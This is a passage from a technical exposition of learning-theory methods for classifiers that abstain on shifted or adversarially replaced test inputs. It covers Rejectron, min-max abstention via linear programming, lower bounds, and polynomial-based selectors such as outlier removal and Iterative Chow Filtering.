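The counting argument covers every set of rivals that Rejectron could choose, so the bound on rejections holds for all test sets at once. The bound therefore holds even against a white-box adversary, who sees h, the training data and the honest test points before replacing any of them. If the adversary replaces 3,000 of 10,000 test points and F is the class of intervals, then with probability at least 99%, the selector accepts at most about 760 points that h mislabels and rejects at most about 760 of the 7,000 remaining honest points. It may reject any number of the 3,000 replacements.

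The adversary may even add correctly labeled training examples of its choice. These examples only remove wrong classifiers from V, but the learner must raise W above the new number of training examples.

The learner needs a batch of test inputs before it can choose which ones to reject, but some systems have to label each input as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that such systems could still run the selector afterwards. An image filter could run it every night and send the rejected images to a person, and a hospital could learn from a cluster of rejected lung scans that a new disease had arrived.

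### Selection without training labels

A variant called URejectron ignores the training labels. In each round it searches for two classifiers in F that agree on all the training inputs but differ on many accepted test points, and it rejects the inputs on which they differ. Its guarantee for a given test set has the same ε as Rejectron's. Because it doesn't use labels, the same selector works with any h in F that fits the training data, whichever f in F is the true classifier. A designer can also pair it with a separately trained classifier that has more than two labels.

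URejectron needs an ERM oracle for pairs of classifiers, which is a harder search, and it may reject points whose labels are not in doubt. Suppose the classifiers are cut-off rules and the training inputs include 5 and 8, both labelled 1, with nothing between them. Every rule in V gives label 1 to a test point at 6. But cut-offs at 5.5 and 7 agree with each other on all the training inputs and disagree on 6, so URejectron rejects that point if enough test points lie nearby. Rejectron accepts it because both of those rules contradict the label at 5.

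### An experiment with handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified URejectron on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten characters. They trained classifiers on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters. Each of their two test sets had 48,000 images, half of them held-out lower-case letters. The other half of the "natural" test set was the same letters in upper case. To fill the other half of the "adversarial" set, they took, for each letter, one image that the classifier had misclassified and made 3,000 near-copies, changing one pixel by at most 4 brightness levels out of 256.

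Their selector used a single round, in which they trained a model to distinguish training images from test images and rejected the images that looked most like test images, with an adjustable threshold. They tried this with a random forest, which had an error rate of 3.6% on ordinary letters, and with a small neural network, which had an error rate of 1.3%. On both test sets, a suitable threshold gave few rejections under P and few errors among the accepted images.

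For comparison, they trained SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns when to abstain using only training data. They set its target acceptance rate to 70%.

| Test images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letters (P) | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural test set | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial test set | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet performed well on upper-case letters but poorly on repeated errors, as expected of a selector fixed before the test inputs arrive. The last error rate, 76.78%, is hard to reconcile with a test set that is half ordinary letters. If SelectiveNet rejected about 21% of those and labelled nearly all the rest correctly, errors could make up at most about 48% of what it accepted. The reported rate may therefore describe only the adversarial half.

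The experiment is weak evidence that the method works in general. Thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to recognize, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover a single round with a trained model and an adjustable threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments are simple and less realistic than tests on explicit images or medical scans. The algorithm has influenced some practical work, since *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) cites Rejectron as the main motivation for its method of detecting shifts.

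### Why the rate cannot be improved

Without a shift, a learner that accepts everything has an error rate of order d/n, up to logarithms. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no PQ learner can achieve this rate for all classes and distributions. In one instance of their construction, F contains the rules that give label 1 to exactly two integers, so d = 2, and n is 10,000. P is uniform over the integers from 1 to 80,000, and Q is uniform over those from 1 to 400. The two integers labeled 1 are drawn at random from 1 to 400. The learner may know all of this except which two integers were drawn.

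Any given integer appears in the training data with probability at most 1/8. With probability at least 1/2, the training data therefore miss at least 200 of the first 400 integers and at least one of the positives. The learner has no reason to treat one unseen integer differently from another, so it has three options for them:

- If it abstains on all of them, it rejects at least 200 of 80,000 integers, or 0.25% of P.
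- If it labels them all 0, it mislabels at least one integer in 400, or 0.25% of Q.
- If it labels them all 1, it mislabels almost half of Q.

In general Q is uniform over √(8dn) integers, and the two options with the lower losses each have a loss of at least √(d/(32n)). Covering fewer integers would reduce the loss from abstaining, and covering more would reduce the loss from labelling them all 0. Unlimited unlabelled test data would not help, because the learner already knows Q in this construction. It lacks training labels in the small region where Q puts all its weight.

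The upper and lower bounds depend on d and n in the same way, up to logarithmic factors, but their values differ greatly. In this example, the lower bound on the expected sum of errors and rejections is 0.125%, while the upper bound from the Rejectron theorem is about 40%. The lower bound also depends on counting rejections under P. Kalai and Kanade instead assign a fixed loss to each abstention under Q, and the term that depends on sample size then falls to order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

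A second construction shows that the test set must be large too. A white-box adversary that supplies m test points picks about √(md) honest test inputs with label 0 and about d/2 inputs with label 1, none of them in the training data. It repeats them all equally often, and the learner cannot distinguish which ones have label 1. Rejecting them all means rejecting about a √(d/m) fraction of the original test set, while labeling them all 0 gives an error rate of the same order. To keep errors and rejections below ε, a learner therefore needs at least order d/ε² training examples and as many test inputs.

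These limits apply to ordinary learners that receive two samples and then answer. *Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples* overcomes the lower bound in a different model, where the learner and the adversary interact through a quantum protocol at test time.

### When no classifier fits both distributions

Outside the realizable case, even the classifier in F that does best on the training and test distributions together may have a small error λ on the training distribution. Another construction by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that errors and rejections together can then be much larger than λ.

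Let F contain the rules that give label 1 to exactly one integer. The training distribution P gives probability 1% to each of ten integers and 90% to an eleventh, and every training label is 0. The test distribution Q is uniform over the first ten, and one of them, chosen at random, has label 1 at test time. The rule that gives label 1 to this integer makes no test errors and errs on 1% of P, so λ is 1%. The learner cannot tell from the training data which integer this is. If it abstains on all ten, it rejects 10% of P, and if it labels them all 0, it mislabels 10% of Q. If it abstains on only some of them, its expected error rate under Q and its rejection rate under P still add up to 10%.

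In general, the construction forces errors plus rejections of order √λ, however much data the learner has. It does this by giving one integer label 0 in training and label 1 at test time, which breaks the covariate shift assumption. The learner cannot detect this change from the training data, because a rule that gives label 1 only to some twelfth integer fits them perfectly.

Rejectron can nearly match this limit if the learner knows a bound on λ and lowers W. With W = n + 1, the best classifier might never qualify as a rival, because it may disagree with h on a few training points. With a smaller W, it qualifies if it disagrees with h on enough test points. It disagrees with h on at most a fraction 2λ of the training points, apart from sampling error, so the stopping rule limits accepted errors to about ε + 2Wλ, plus the best classifier's own test errors. The fraction of test points removed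 in each round is at least W times the fraction of training points removed, so Rejectron rejects at most a fraction 1/W of the training data. Choosing W of order 1/√λ makes both bounds of order √λ.

The constants are again large. With unlimited data and λ = 1%, and with no test errors by the best classifier, the theorem limits errors to about 28% and rejections to about 57%. For λ = 0.01% the limits are about 2.8% and 5.7%. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a sharper bound for the classes and training distributions that their method covers. If r is the limit on the rejection rate under P, their limit on accepted error mass under Q is

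λ_test + (λ + the lowest training error in F)/r + ε,

where λ_test is the test error of the same best classifier. With the values from the example and r = 10%, this gives 10% plus ε, which is close to the best possible there.

Random labelling mistakes do not impose the same limit. Suppose f is in F and each training label is independently wrong with some probability below 1/2. Goldwasser and colleagues then use a second, larger training set to correct the n labels of the first, and run Rejectron on the corrected examples as in the realizable case. Getting all n labels right requires a second set of order dn²/δ² examples, and more if the noise rate is close to 1/2. For d = 2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that is at least two trillion examples times an unspecified constant.

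## How does a linear program choose which test points to reject?

A PQ learner limits errors and rejections separately. Chow's loss combines them into one quantity by assigning a loss of 1 to a wrong label and α to an abstention, but a learner cannot minimize it directly because it depends on the unknown f. Kalai and Kanade instead minimize the largest loss that could result if f were any classifier in the version space V, a method they call min-max abstention.

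The learner fits h to the training data and then receives n unlabelled test points. For each point i it chooses a probability aᵢ of abstaining. If the true rule were some rival g in V, the average loss on the test set would be

L(g, a) = (1/n) · Σᵢ [α·aᵢ + (1 − aᵢ)·eᵢ(g)],

where eᵢ(g) is 1 if g and h label point i differently and 0 if they agree. For any one rival, this is a linear function of a. The learner's problem is therefore a linear program:

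minimize t, subject to L(g, a) ≤ t for every g in V and 0 ≤ aᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

Rivals that label the test points identically give the same constraint, so the program needs one constraint for each way the classifiers in V can label the test set. With 100,000 test points and a VC dimension of 10, there can be about 10⁴³ constraints.

### An example with ten test points

This invented example is small enough to solve by hand. Let α be 0.4, and let V contain h and ten rivals. Three rivals differ from h on the pairs of points {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, respectively. The other seven each differ from h on just one of the points 4 to 10.

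Every point is in dispute, so the unanimity rule would reject all ten, at a loss of 0.4. Accepting all ten risks two errors, a loss of 0.2. The best yes-or-no choice is to reject two of the first three points. The two abstentions add 0.8 to the total, and no rival can then cause more than one error, so the worst-case loss is (0.8 + 1)/10 = 0.18.

Random abstention lowers the worst loss. Suppose the learner abstains with probability 1/2 on each of points 1 to 3 and accepts the rest. The expected penalty for abstaining is 3 × 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.6. A rival that differs from h on two of the first three points causes 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 expected error, and so does a rival that differs on one later point. The worst loss is (0.6 + 1)/10 = 0.16.

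Drawing f at random shows that no choice of a can have a worst loss below 0.16. Each of the three pairs has probability 0.2, and the other seven rivals share the remaining 0.4 equally. Two of the pairs contain point 1, so h is wrong there with probability 0.4. Abstaining also gives a loss of 0.4, so point 1 adds 0.4 to the expected total whatever the learner does, and so do points 2 and 3. On each of the seven later points, h is wrong with probability 0.4/7, or about 0.057. Accepting gives a smaller loss there than abstaining, so together these points add at least 0.4. The expected total is therefore at least 1.6, or 0.16 per point. The worst rival causes at least as much loss as the average one, so the worst loss is also at least 0.16.

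The probabilities in this argument are a solution of the dual program. For any mixture of rivals, let qᵢ be the probability that a rival drawn from it disagrees with h on point i. The worst loss is then at least

(1/n) · Σᵢ min(α, qᵢ),

and by duality the best mixture makes this equal to the optimum. The learner ends up following Chow's rule against that mixture. It abstains where qᵢ exceeds α and accepts where qᵢ is below α, and it needs to randomize only where the two are equal. The mixture supplies a worst-case substitute for the error probabilities that Chow's rule needs.

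The choice of α matters a great deal on a small test set. With α = 0.1, it is best to reject all ten points in the example, because one error counts as much as ten abstentions.

The 0.16 is also an average over the learner's random choices. If the learner decides independently for each point, it accepts all of the first three points one time in eight, and a rival that differs on two of them then causes a loss of 0.2. The average is still valid if f and the test points are fixed before the learner randomizes, but an adversary who could see the random choices before picking f and the test points would gain an advantage.

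In *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, Balsubramani (2016) had already studied a similar game on unlabelled test points, with a fixed penalty for abstaining. The learner has an ensemble of classifiers and an upper limit on each one's error rate, and the adversary may choose any labels consistent with those limits. The optimal learner takes a weighted vote and abstains with a probability that falls as the vote becomes more decisive. Finding the weights is a convex problem with only one variable per classifier, which is far easier than searching V. But the error limits come from labelled data assumed to have the same distribution as the test data, so they may no longer hold once the inputs shift, whereas whether f is in V does not depend on Q.

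### Finding the worst rival with flipped labels

No computer could list all 10⁴³ constraints, but the learner only needs a way to find the most violated constraint for any proposed a, which means finding the rival with the largest loss. Goldwasser and colleagues used flipped labels and an ERM oracle for this search in Rejectron, and Kalai and Kanade adapted the method to fractional abstention.

With n training examples and n test points, the artificial dataset now contains 4n² copies of each training example and 3n(1 − aᵢ) copies, rounded down, of each test point with its label flipped. Test points that the learner is more likely to accept therefore carry more weight.

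In the example n is 10, so each training example appears 400 times. If the learner proposes to accept everything, each test point appears 30 times with a flipped label, for 300 copies in all. A classifier that gets even one training example wrong makes at least 400 errors, while h makes only 300, so the oracle must return a classifier in V. In V, the rivals that differ from h on two points make 240 errors and the other rivals make 270, so the oracle returns a rival that differs on two points. At the optimal a, points 1 to 3 appear 15 times each, and all ten rivals make 225 errors because all ten constraints hold with equality.

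Rounding the number of copies can cause the oracle to return a rival other than the worst one, but that rival's loss is within 1/(3n) of the maximum.

The rival also tells the learner which other proposals to discard. Suppose the learner proposes to accept everything and the oracle returns the rival for {1, 2}. Any proposal b with a lower loss against this rival must satisfy

0.6(b₁ + b₂) > 0.4(b₃ + … + b₁₀).

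The learner can discard any proposal that fails this inequality, because the proposal's worst loss is at least as high as that of accepting everything. A subroutine that supplies such an inequality is called a separation oracle.

The ellipsoid method uses these inequalities to find a solution. It starts with a ball that contains every possible a, and queries the oracle at the centre. The inequality cuts the ball in half, and the method encloses the half that may contain better proposals in a new, smaller ellipsoid. If a later centre has a coordinate below 0 or above 1, the method uses the violated limit as the cut and does not need a search. The proposals with nearly optimal loss fill a region of a certain minimum volume, so by the time the ellipsoids shrink below that volume, at least one centre must have been nearly optimal. Kalai and Kanade prove that after a number of oracle calls polynomial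 in n, the best centre has a worst loss within 1/n of the optimum.

The ellipsoid method takes a polynomial number of steps but can still be slow. It needs on the order of n² steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor, so 100,000 test points would take ten billion steps, most of which could need a call to the oracle. Kalai and Kanade note that simpler methods would suffice because the learner needs only moderate accuracy. Each oracle call also has to solve an ERM problem, which is intractable for many classes.

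### The certificate

In the realizable case f is in V, so the largest loss over V is a certified upper bound on the learner's loss on this test set. The learner computes this bound by adding 1/(3n) to the loss of the rival that the oracle returns, to allow for rounding.

The learner also knows how often it abstains, so it can separate the loss due to abstentions from the loss due to errors. In the ten-point example, abstentions account for 0.06 of the 0.16, so the expected fraction of test points that the learner accepts and misclassifies is at most 0.10, or one point in ten. The dual mixture also proves that no other choice of abstentions could have had a lower certified loss with the same h.

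If ordinary neural network training replaces the ERM oracle, the loss of the rival it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, accept this limitation and state it as an assumption. To bound the error of a classifier h that never abstains, they train a second network, the critic, to agree with h on inputs from P and disagree with it on inputs from Q. The bound is the error of h under P, plus the difference between the critic's two disagreement rates, plus an allowance for sampling error.

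It holds if this difference is at least as large for the critic as for f. That is plausible when the shift to Q occurs naturally, because f was not chosen to disagree with h. But an adversary who knows h could look for inputs where f disagrees with h and trained critics do not. According to *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025), the bound's accuracy also depends on how rich the critic's class is and on how well its training loss stands in for actual disagreement.

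### The adversary's gain from replacing test points

A certificate is useful only if its value is small. To bound that value in advance, Kalai and Kanade compare the learner with one that can identify the test points an adversary has altered.

Suppose the adversary replaces m of n honest test points. One option open to the learner is to abstain on exactly those m points and accept the others. The abstentions would cost αm/n. The remaining points are all honest, so the errors would cost at most the largest fraction of the original test set on which some rival in V disagrees with h. Call this fraction R. The learner does not know which points to reject, but it has minimized the worst loss over every possible choice, including this one. Therefore

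true loss ≤ worst loss of the learner's choice ≤ worst loss of rejecting the m altered points ≤ αm/n + R.

The adversary can't influence R, which depends only on the training data, h and the honest test points. With probability at least 1 − δ, R is small enough that the learner's loss, including the allowance of 1/n for imperfect optimization, satisfies

loss ≤ αm/n + (2d·log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n

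for every altered test set at once. The proof would also work if the learner used the best yes-or-no choice, so random abstention is there to make the problem tractable and can only lower the certified loss.

Take the earlier case of intervals, where an adversary replaces 3,000 of 10,000 test points, and let α be 0.1. With probability at least 99%, the loss is at most 0.03 + 0.0064, which is equivalent to about 364 errors over the whole test set. If the learner rejects exactly the altered points, those rejections account for 300 of the 364, so it makes at most 64 errors. Rejectron's guarantee allowed 760 errors. However, a total of 364 also permits 3,640 rejections and no errors, and the theorem does not separately limit how many of the rejected points are unaltered. Rejectron limits the number of unaltered points rejected to about 760.

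Kalai and Kanade also show that choosing h and the abstentions together would roughly halve the second term of the bound. But fixing h first lets a designer add the selector to an existing classifier, provided that classifier fits the training data.

### Bounds for a shifted distribution

The same comparison works when the test points come from a distribution Q. The altered points are then the ones that must change to turn the sample from Q into one from P, on average a fraction equal to the total variation distance, TV(P, Q). This gives

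expected loss ≤ α·TV(P, Q) + 2d·log₂(3n)/n.

For d = 10, n = 100,000, α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.3, the first term is 0.03 and the second is about 0.0036, so the bound is about 0.034. Rejecting the whole test set would give a loss of 0.1. Rejectron's guarantee for a given test set bounds the loss at about 0.068, even with its error limit tuned to this α.

Only the first term is due to the shift. The second is the usual error from learning from n examples. Kalai and Kanade call the region where Q greatly exceeds P an "unknown unknown" because the learner knows neither distribution. Even so, their bound is essentially the one they could prove for a learner that knew both.

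Total variation distance charges for every excess of Q over P, however harmless. A sharper bound charges only where Q exceeds k times P, for some k of at least 1. Define

Dₖ = Σₓ max(Q(x) − k·P(x), 0),

which equals the total variation distance when k = 1. For every k,

expected loss ≤ α·Dₖ + 2dk·log₂(3n)/n.

The proof compares the learner with one that abstains only on the excess of Q over k·P. Q's remaining mass is at most k times P's mass, so errors grow by a factor of at most k. The algorithm does not depend on k, so the bound holds for the best k without the learner having to choose it.

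In the earlier example, with P uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and Q uniform on its lower half, the first bound is about 0.054 for the same d, n and α. Because D₂ is zero, the second bound with k = 2 is about 0.0073, and none of it comes from abstaining.

These bounds extend to future inputs from Q. To decide whether to abstain on a new input, the learner substitutes it for one of the stored test points, solves the program again, and abstains with the probability the solution assigns to the new input. The expected loss has the same bound, but each new input requires a full optimization.

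### Why there is no square root

The sample-size term in these bounds is of order d/n up to logarithms, while no PQ learner can guarantee errors plus rejections below order √(d/n). This is partly a real improvement, because when P and Q are the same, min-max abstention has an expected loss of order d/n, as good as ordinary learning, while Rejectron's guarantee is still of order √(d/n).

The rest comes from how the loss is counted. In the earlier lower-bound instance, where P was uniform over 80,000 integers and Q over the first 400, the total variation distance is 99.5%. The fixed-cost bound therefore allows a loss of 0.995α, which a learner could nearly meet by rejecting the entire test set. In the hard instances for PQ learning, Q puts far more mass than P on a small region, and the term α·TV(P, Q) covers the loss from abstaining on almost all of that region.

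A fixed-cost learner can also meet PQ guarantees if its test set is changed. Kalai and Kanade mix the unlabelled inputs so that each comes from Q with probability λ = √(d/n) and from P otherwise, and they set the rejection cost α to about λ. The rejection rate under P and the error rate under Q then each have a weight of about λ in the loss on the mixture. Since the mixture is within distance λ of P, the expected loss on it is at most αλ plus a term of order d/n. Dividing by λ bounds the expected sum of the two rates by order √(d/n), up to logarithms. Conversely, a PQ guarantee implies only a fixed-cost bound whose sample-size term is of order √(d/n) rather than d/n.

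### Why the bound for a shift is an average

The adversarial bound holds with high probability, but the bounds for a shifted distribution hold only in expectation. Kalai and Kanade show why with the earlier two-input example, in which Q produces the unfamiliar input 2 half the time. Abstaining on it incurs a loss of α each time, and if α is below 1/2, no way of guessing its label reliably gives a lower loss.

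With 10,000 test points, input 2 appears 5,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 50, and about 2% of the time it appears at least 5,100 times. In those cases, a learner that abstains on every copy of input 2 has a loss of at least 0.51α, which exceeds α times the total variation distance, 0.5α. In general, every learner's loss exceeds α times the distance by an amount of order α/√n with constant probability, so a high-probability bound in terms of the distance must include a term of that size.

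This variation comes from drawing the test set, so a better learner could not remove it. The adversarial bound avoids it by using the number of points actually altered rather than the expected number. With α = 0.1 and n = 100,000 test points, α/√n is about 0.0003, less than a tenth of the sample-size term in the earlier calculation.

### Abstaining in linear regression

The min-max approach also works when the learner predicts a number. In linear regression, the target function is f(x) = w·x, where w is an unknown weight vector. Kalai and Kanade assume that the inputs and w have length at most 1. They also assume that the training labels lie between −1 and 1 and are noisy but equal f(x) on average. The loss for an accepted point is the squared difference between the prediction h(x) and f(x).

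With noisy labels, f will not fit the training data exactly, so the learner needs a different version space. It fits h by least squares and keeps every linear function whose mean squared difference from h on the training inputs is at most some tolerance. A tolerance of order 1/√n, with a suitable constant and a factor for the failure probability, is large enough to include f with high probability.

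The linear program for a is the same as before, with squared differences in place of eᵢ(g), but label flipping no longer finds the worst rival, because a number has no opposite label. The learner must instead find the w that maximizes

Σᵢ (1 − aᵢ)(w·xᵢ − w_h·xᵢ)²,

where w_h is the weight vector of h. This is a convex function of w, and maximizing one is intractable in general. In one dimension it is easy. If the possible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 and h has weight 0.5, the worst rival is at one of the two ends. In many dimensions the possible weights have a whole surface as their boundary, and a local search can stop at a point that is worse than its neighbours but far from the worst.

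Two facts about linear regression rescue the method. The tolerance confines w to an ellipsoid, and the limit on its length confines it to a ball. Optimizing a quadratic function over the intersection of two ellipsoids is the Celis-Dennis-Tapia problem, and Bienstock (2014), in *A note on polynomial solvability of the CDT problem*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for it. His solver may violate the two constraints very slightly, so Kalai and Kanade tighten them a little first. The whole procedure then runs in polynomial time with no ERM oracle, and

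expected loss ≤ α·TV(P, Q) + κ·log(n)/√n,

where κ is an unspecified constant. The sample-size term falls much more slowly than in noise-free classification. With 100,000 examples, log(n)/√n is about 0.036 even before multiplying by κ, ten times the corresponding term in the classification example.

Bienstock's result is mainly theoretical, but practical methods exist for the same problem. *A Slightly Lifted Convex Relaxation for Nonconvex Quadratic Programming with Ball Constraints* (2023) describes a convex relaxation that solved every instance in a test set from the literature. Kalai and Kanade's statistical argument extends beyond linear regression to convex classes of limited complexity, but they know of no efficient way to find the worst rival for those classes.

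## What can replace the search over all rival classifiers?

Rejectron and min-max abstention both search F for the rival that would cause the most errors on the accepted test points, and for many classes this search is intractable. Classifiers are hard to search because their outputs jump between 0 and 1, and the average of two classifiers is usually not a classifier. Polynomials are easier to search because a polynomial's value at a given input is linear in its coefficients, so a convex program can search all polynomials of a given degree at once.

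Recent PQ learners search over low-degree polynomials instead of rival classifiers. A low-degree polynomial rarely equals f, but it can bound f from above or below, which is enough because a certificate needs only an upper bound on errors. These learners need an assumption about P because the polynomials are close to f only on average under P. Without such an assumption, efficient PQ learning is probably impossible even for very simple classes.

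### Polynomials above and below f

Two polynomials sandwich f if, at every possible input x,

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x).

Suppose the inputs run from −1 to 1, P is uniform, and f gives label 1 to inputs at or above 0. One sandwiching pair is

p_down(x) = (x² + x)/2 and p_up(x) = 1 + (x − x²)/2.

p_down is at most 0 and p_up is at least 0 when x < 0, and p_down is at most 1 and p_up is at least 1 when x ≥ 0. The gap between them is 1 − x², which averages 2/3 under P. No other pair of quadratics has a smaller average gap, but polynomials of degree 4 can reduce it to 4/9, and for a large degree ℓ the smallest possible average gap is about π/ℓ.

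Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026), in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*, contrast sandwiching with ordinary approximation, where a polynomial only has to be close to f on average and may cross it anywhere. Ordinary approximation is enough for learning under P but not under a shifted distribution Q, because an adversary can put all of Q where the approximation is poor. The sandwich inequalities hold at those inputs too.

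The L1 gap is the average of p_up − p_down under P, and the L2 gap is the square root of the average of (p_up − p_down)². A small L2 gap implies a small L1 gap, but not the reverse. For example, if p_up − p_down is 10 on 0.1% of P and zero elsewhere, the L1 gap is 0.01 and the L2 gap is about 0.32. The sandwiching degree of F is the degree at which every classifier in F has a pair (p_down, p_up) with a gap of at most some ε.

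To construct such pairs, Klivans and colleagues first replace the jump in f with a steep ramp, placed just outside the region with label 1 for the upper polynomial and just inside it for the lower one. The ramps are continuous, so polynomials can approximate them closely within a large ball. Adding a second polynomial, which is tiny near the centre and enormous outside the ball, keeps the upper polynomial above f everywhere. Subtracting such a polynomial keeps the lower one below f. For a gap of 0.1 under a Gaussian P, any function of k halfspaces (linear separators that need not pass through the origin) has a sandwiching degree of about k⁵, up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was exponential in k.

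### Fitting h with a linear program

The learner first needs a classifier h with few errors under P. Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio showed in 2008 how to find one with L1 polynomial regression, which chooses the polynomial p of degree at most ℓ that minimizes the sum of |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ| over the training examples. *Smoothed Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) describes the first step as expanding each input into all its monomials, such as x₁ or x₁x₂², so that p becomes a weighted sum of known numbers. As *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (2014) notes, the minimization is then a linear program. With one extra variable tᵢ for each example, it is

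minimize t₁ + … + tₙ, subject to −tᵢ ≤ p(xᵢ) − yᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i.

The learner then picks a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and lets h(x) = 1 when p(x) ≥ θ. If it drew θ at random, the chance of mislabelling example i would be at most |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|. For example, if the label is 1 and p(xᵢ) is 0.7, h errs only when θ exceeds 0.7, which happens 30% of the time. Some threshold therefore has a training error rate no higher than the average of |p(xᵢ) − yᵢ|. That average is no higher than it would be for a polynomial close to the best classifier in F. Apart from sampling error, h's error rate therefore exceeds that of the best classifier in F by at most the average distance between that classifier and the polynomial close to it.

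This works even when no classifier in F fits the labels, and it needs no ERM oracle. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) calls it the standard method for efficient learning of this kind. The computation it requires grows with the number of monomials. With 100 input coordinates, there are 176,851 monomials of degree at most 3 and about 97 million of degree at most 5.

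### Removing outliers by their squares

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), Goel, Shetty and colleagues built, for several standard classes, the first PQ learners that need no oracle and whose running time is not exponential in the number of coordinates. Their selector ignores the labels. In each round, among polynomials p of degree at most ℓ whose square averages at most 1 on the training inputs, it finds the one for which p² has the largest sum over the accepted test points. This amounts to finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix, which is fast. If the sum is too large, p² must exceed some threshold on a much larger share of the test points than of the training inputs. The selector then rejects every input where p² exceeds that threshold and starts the next round.

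With a parameter α that the designer chooses, the final selector s satisfies, with high probability,

- average of s·p² under Q ≤ (200/α) × average of p² under P, for every polynomial p of degree at most ℓ;
- rejection rate under P ≤ α × total variation distance between P and Q + ε/2.

Suppose P is Gaussian and f gives label 1 only to inputs that lie more than 5 standard deviations from the origin in some direction w. About 3 in ten million inputs drawn from P have label 1, so the training labels will almost certainly all be 0 and give the learner no information about w. The learner therefore outputs 0 everywhere, and an adversary who knows w could fill the test set with inputs that have label 1.

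The selector stops this attack without knowing w, because the first guarantee covers every polynomial of the given degree and therefore every direction. For p(x) = (w·x)¹², the average of p² under P is about 3.2 × 10¹¹, while every input with label 1 has a p² above 6.0 × 10¹⁶. With α = 0.1, the accepted test mass with label 1 is therefore at most 2,000 × 3.2 × 10¹¹ / (6.0 × 10¹⁶), or about 1.1%. Goel and colleagues use this idea to PQ learn halfspaces under a Gaussian P in time N^(O(log(1/ε))), where N is the number of coordinates and the labels are realizable. The outlier removal also works against a white-box adversary.

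For other classes, they fit a polynomial q to labels of −1 and 1 by least squares and let h output its sign. Wherever h is wrong, (f − q)² is at least 1, so the average of s·(f − q)² under Q is an upper bound on the accepted error mass. The first guarantee does not apply to this square, since f is not a polynomial. But f is never further from p_down than p_up is, which gives

(f − q)² ≤ 2(p_up − p_down)² + 2(p_down − q)².

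Both terms on the right are squares of polynomials, so the selector limits their averages under Q to a multiple of their averages under P. The first of those averages is small only if the L2 gap is small. In March 2026, Klivans and colleagues still listed whether a small L1 gap would be enough as an open question.

### Why the averages need not match

Chandrasekaran and colleagues answered that question two months later with Iterative Chow Filtering. It grew out of work on testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), where the learner either rejects the whole test set or returns a classifier with small test error. One TDS method relies on the L1 gap alone. It accepts the test set only if every low-degree monomial, and every such monomial multiplied by h, has nearly the same average under Q as under P. The averages involving h are called the Chow parameters of h, after Chow's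 1961 work on threshold functions.

A very small shift can make such a test reject. If P is a standard Gaussian, x⁴ averages 3, and moving one input in 10,000 to x = 20 raises that average by about 16. Removing that input would solve the problem, so removing points until the averages match might turn the test into a selector.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues give an example in which no useful selector can do this. P is uniform from −1 to 1, Q is uniform from 0 to 1, and h gives label 1 to inputs at or above 0. The average of h under P is 1/2. Q gives any region at most twice the probability that P does, so a selector that rejects at most 10% of P rejects at most 20% of Q. Since h labels every input from Q 1, the inputs that are both accepted and labeled 1 make up at least 80% of Q, far from 1/2. The shift is still harmless, because it can at most double the error rate of h.

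The filter therefore requires only an inequality. For every nonnegative low-degree polynomial p, the average of s·h·p under Q must be at most about R times the average of h·p under P, and the same must hold with 1 − h in place of h. In the example, both inequalities hold for R = 2 when the filter rejects nothing.

### From errors under P to errors under Q

These inequalities carry the small error rate of h over from P to the accepted part of Q. Write E_P and E_Q for averages under P and Q, and let γ be the L1 gap of a sandwiching pair for f. Suppose that

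E_Q[s·h·(1 − p_down)] ≤ R × E_P[h·(1 − p_down)] and

E_Q[s·(1 − h)·p_up] ≤ R × E_P[(1 − h)·p_up].

Then

accepted error mass under Q ≤ R × (error rate of h under P + γ).

The proof has four steps.

1. An error is either an input with h = 1 and f = 0, where h·(1 − f) equals 1, or an input with h = 0 and f = 1, where (1 − h)·f equals 1. The accepted error mass is therefore E_Q[s·h·(1 − f)] + E_Q[s·(1 − h)·f].
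2. At every input, 1 − f is at most 1 − p_down, and f is at most p_up. Replacing f by these polynomials can only increase the sum, wherever Q puts its mass.
3. By the two assumed inequalities, the new sum is at most R times the same sum under P.
4. Under P, putting f back in place of the polynomials lowers the sum by at most γ. At each input only one of h and 1 − h is nonzero, and neither polynomial differs from f by more than p_up − p_down. What remains is the error rate of h under P.

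With R = 10, an error rate of 0.1% under P and a gap of 0.1%, the accepted error mass is at most 2%. The argument has no squared terms, so the L1 gap is enough. This is possible because the filter uses h directly, whereas the 2024 selector uses only the inputs.

### One round of the filter

The learner does not know f, so it cannot check the two inequalities for p_up and p_down specifically. Instead, it enforces them for all polynomials of degree at most ℓ. Multiplying a polynomial by a positive number scales both sides of an inequality equally, so the filter only needs to consider small polynomials. These are the ones for which h·|p| averages at most 2ε/(2R + ε) on the training inputs, which is slightly less than ε/R, and the average of p² is also limited. For each of them, the filter must keep the average of h·p over the test set at or below ε, counting rejected points as zero.

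It first rejects any input where some allowed polynomial exceeds a large cap B in the region it is testing. Each round then has four steps.

1. Find the allowed polynomial p for which h·p has the highest average over the test set, with rejected points counted as zero. Do the same with 1 − h in place of h, and keep whichever average is higher.
2. If this average is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest threshold τ such that the share of test points that are still accepted and have h·|p| > τ is at least R times the share of training inputs with h·|p| > τ, plus a small constant Δ. (If 1 − h gave the higher average, use it here instead of h.)
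4. Reject every input above the threshold and return to step 1.

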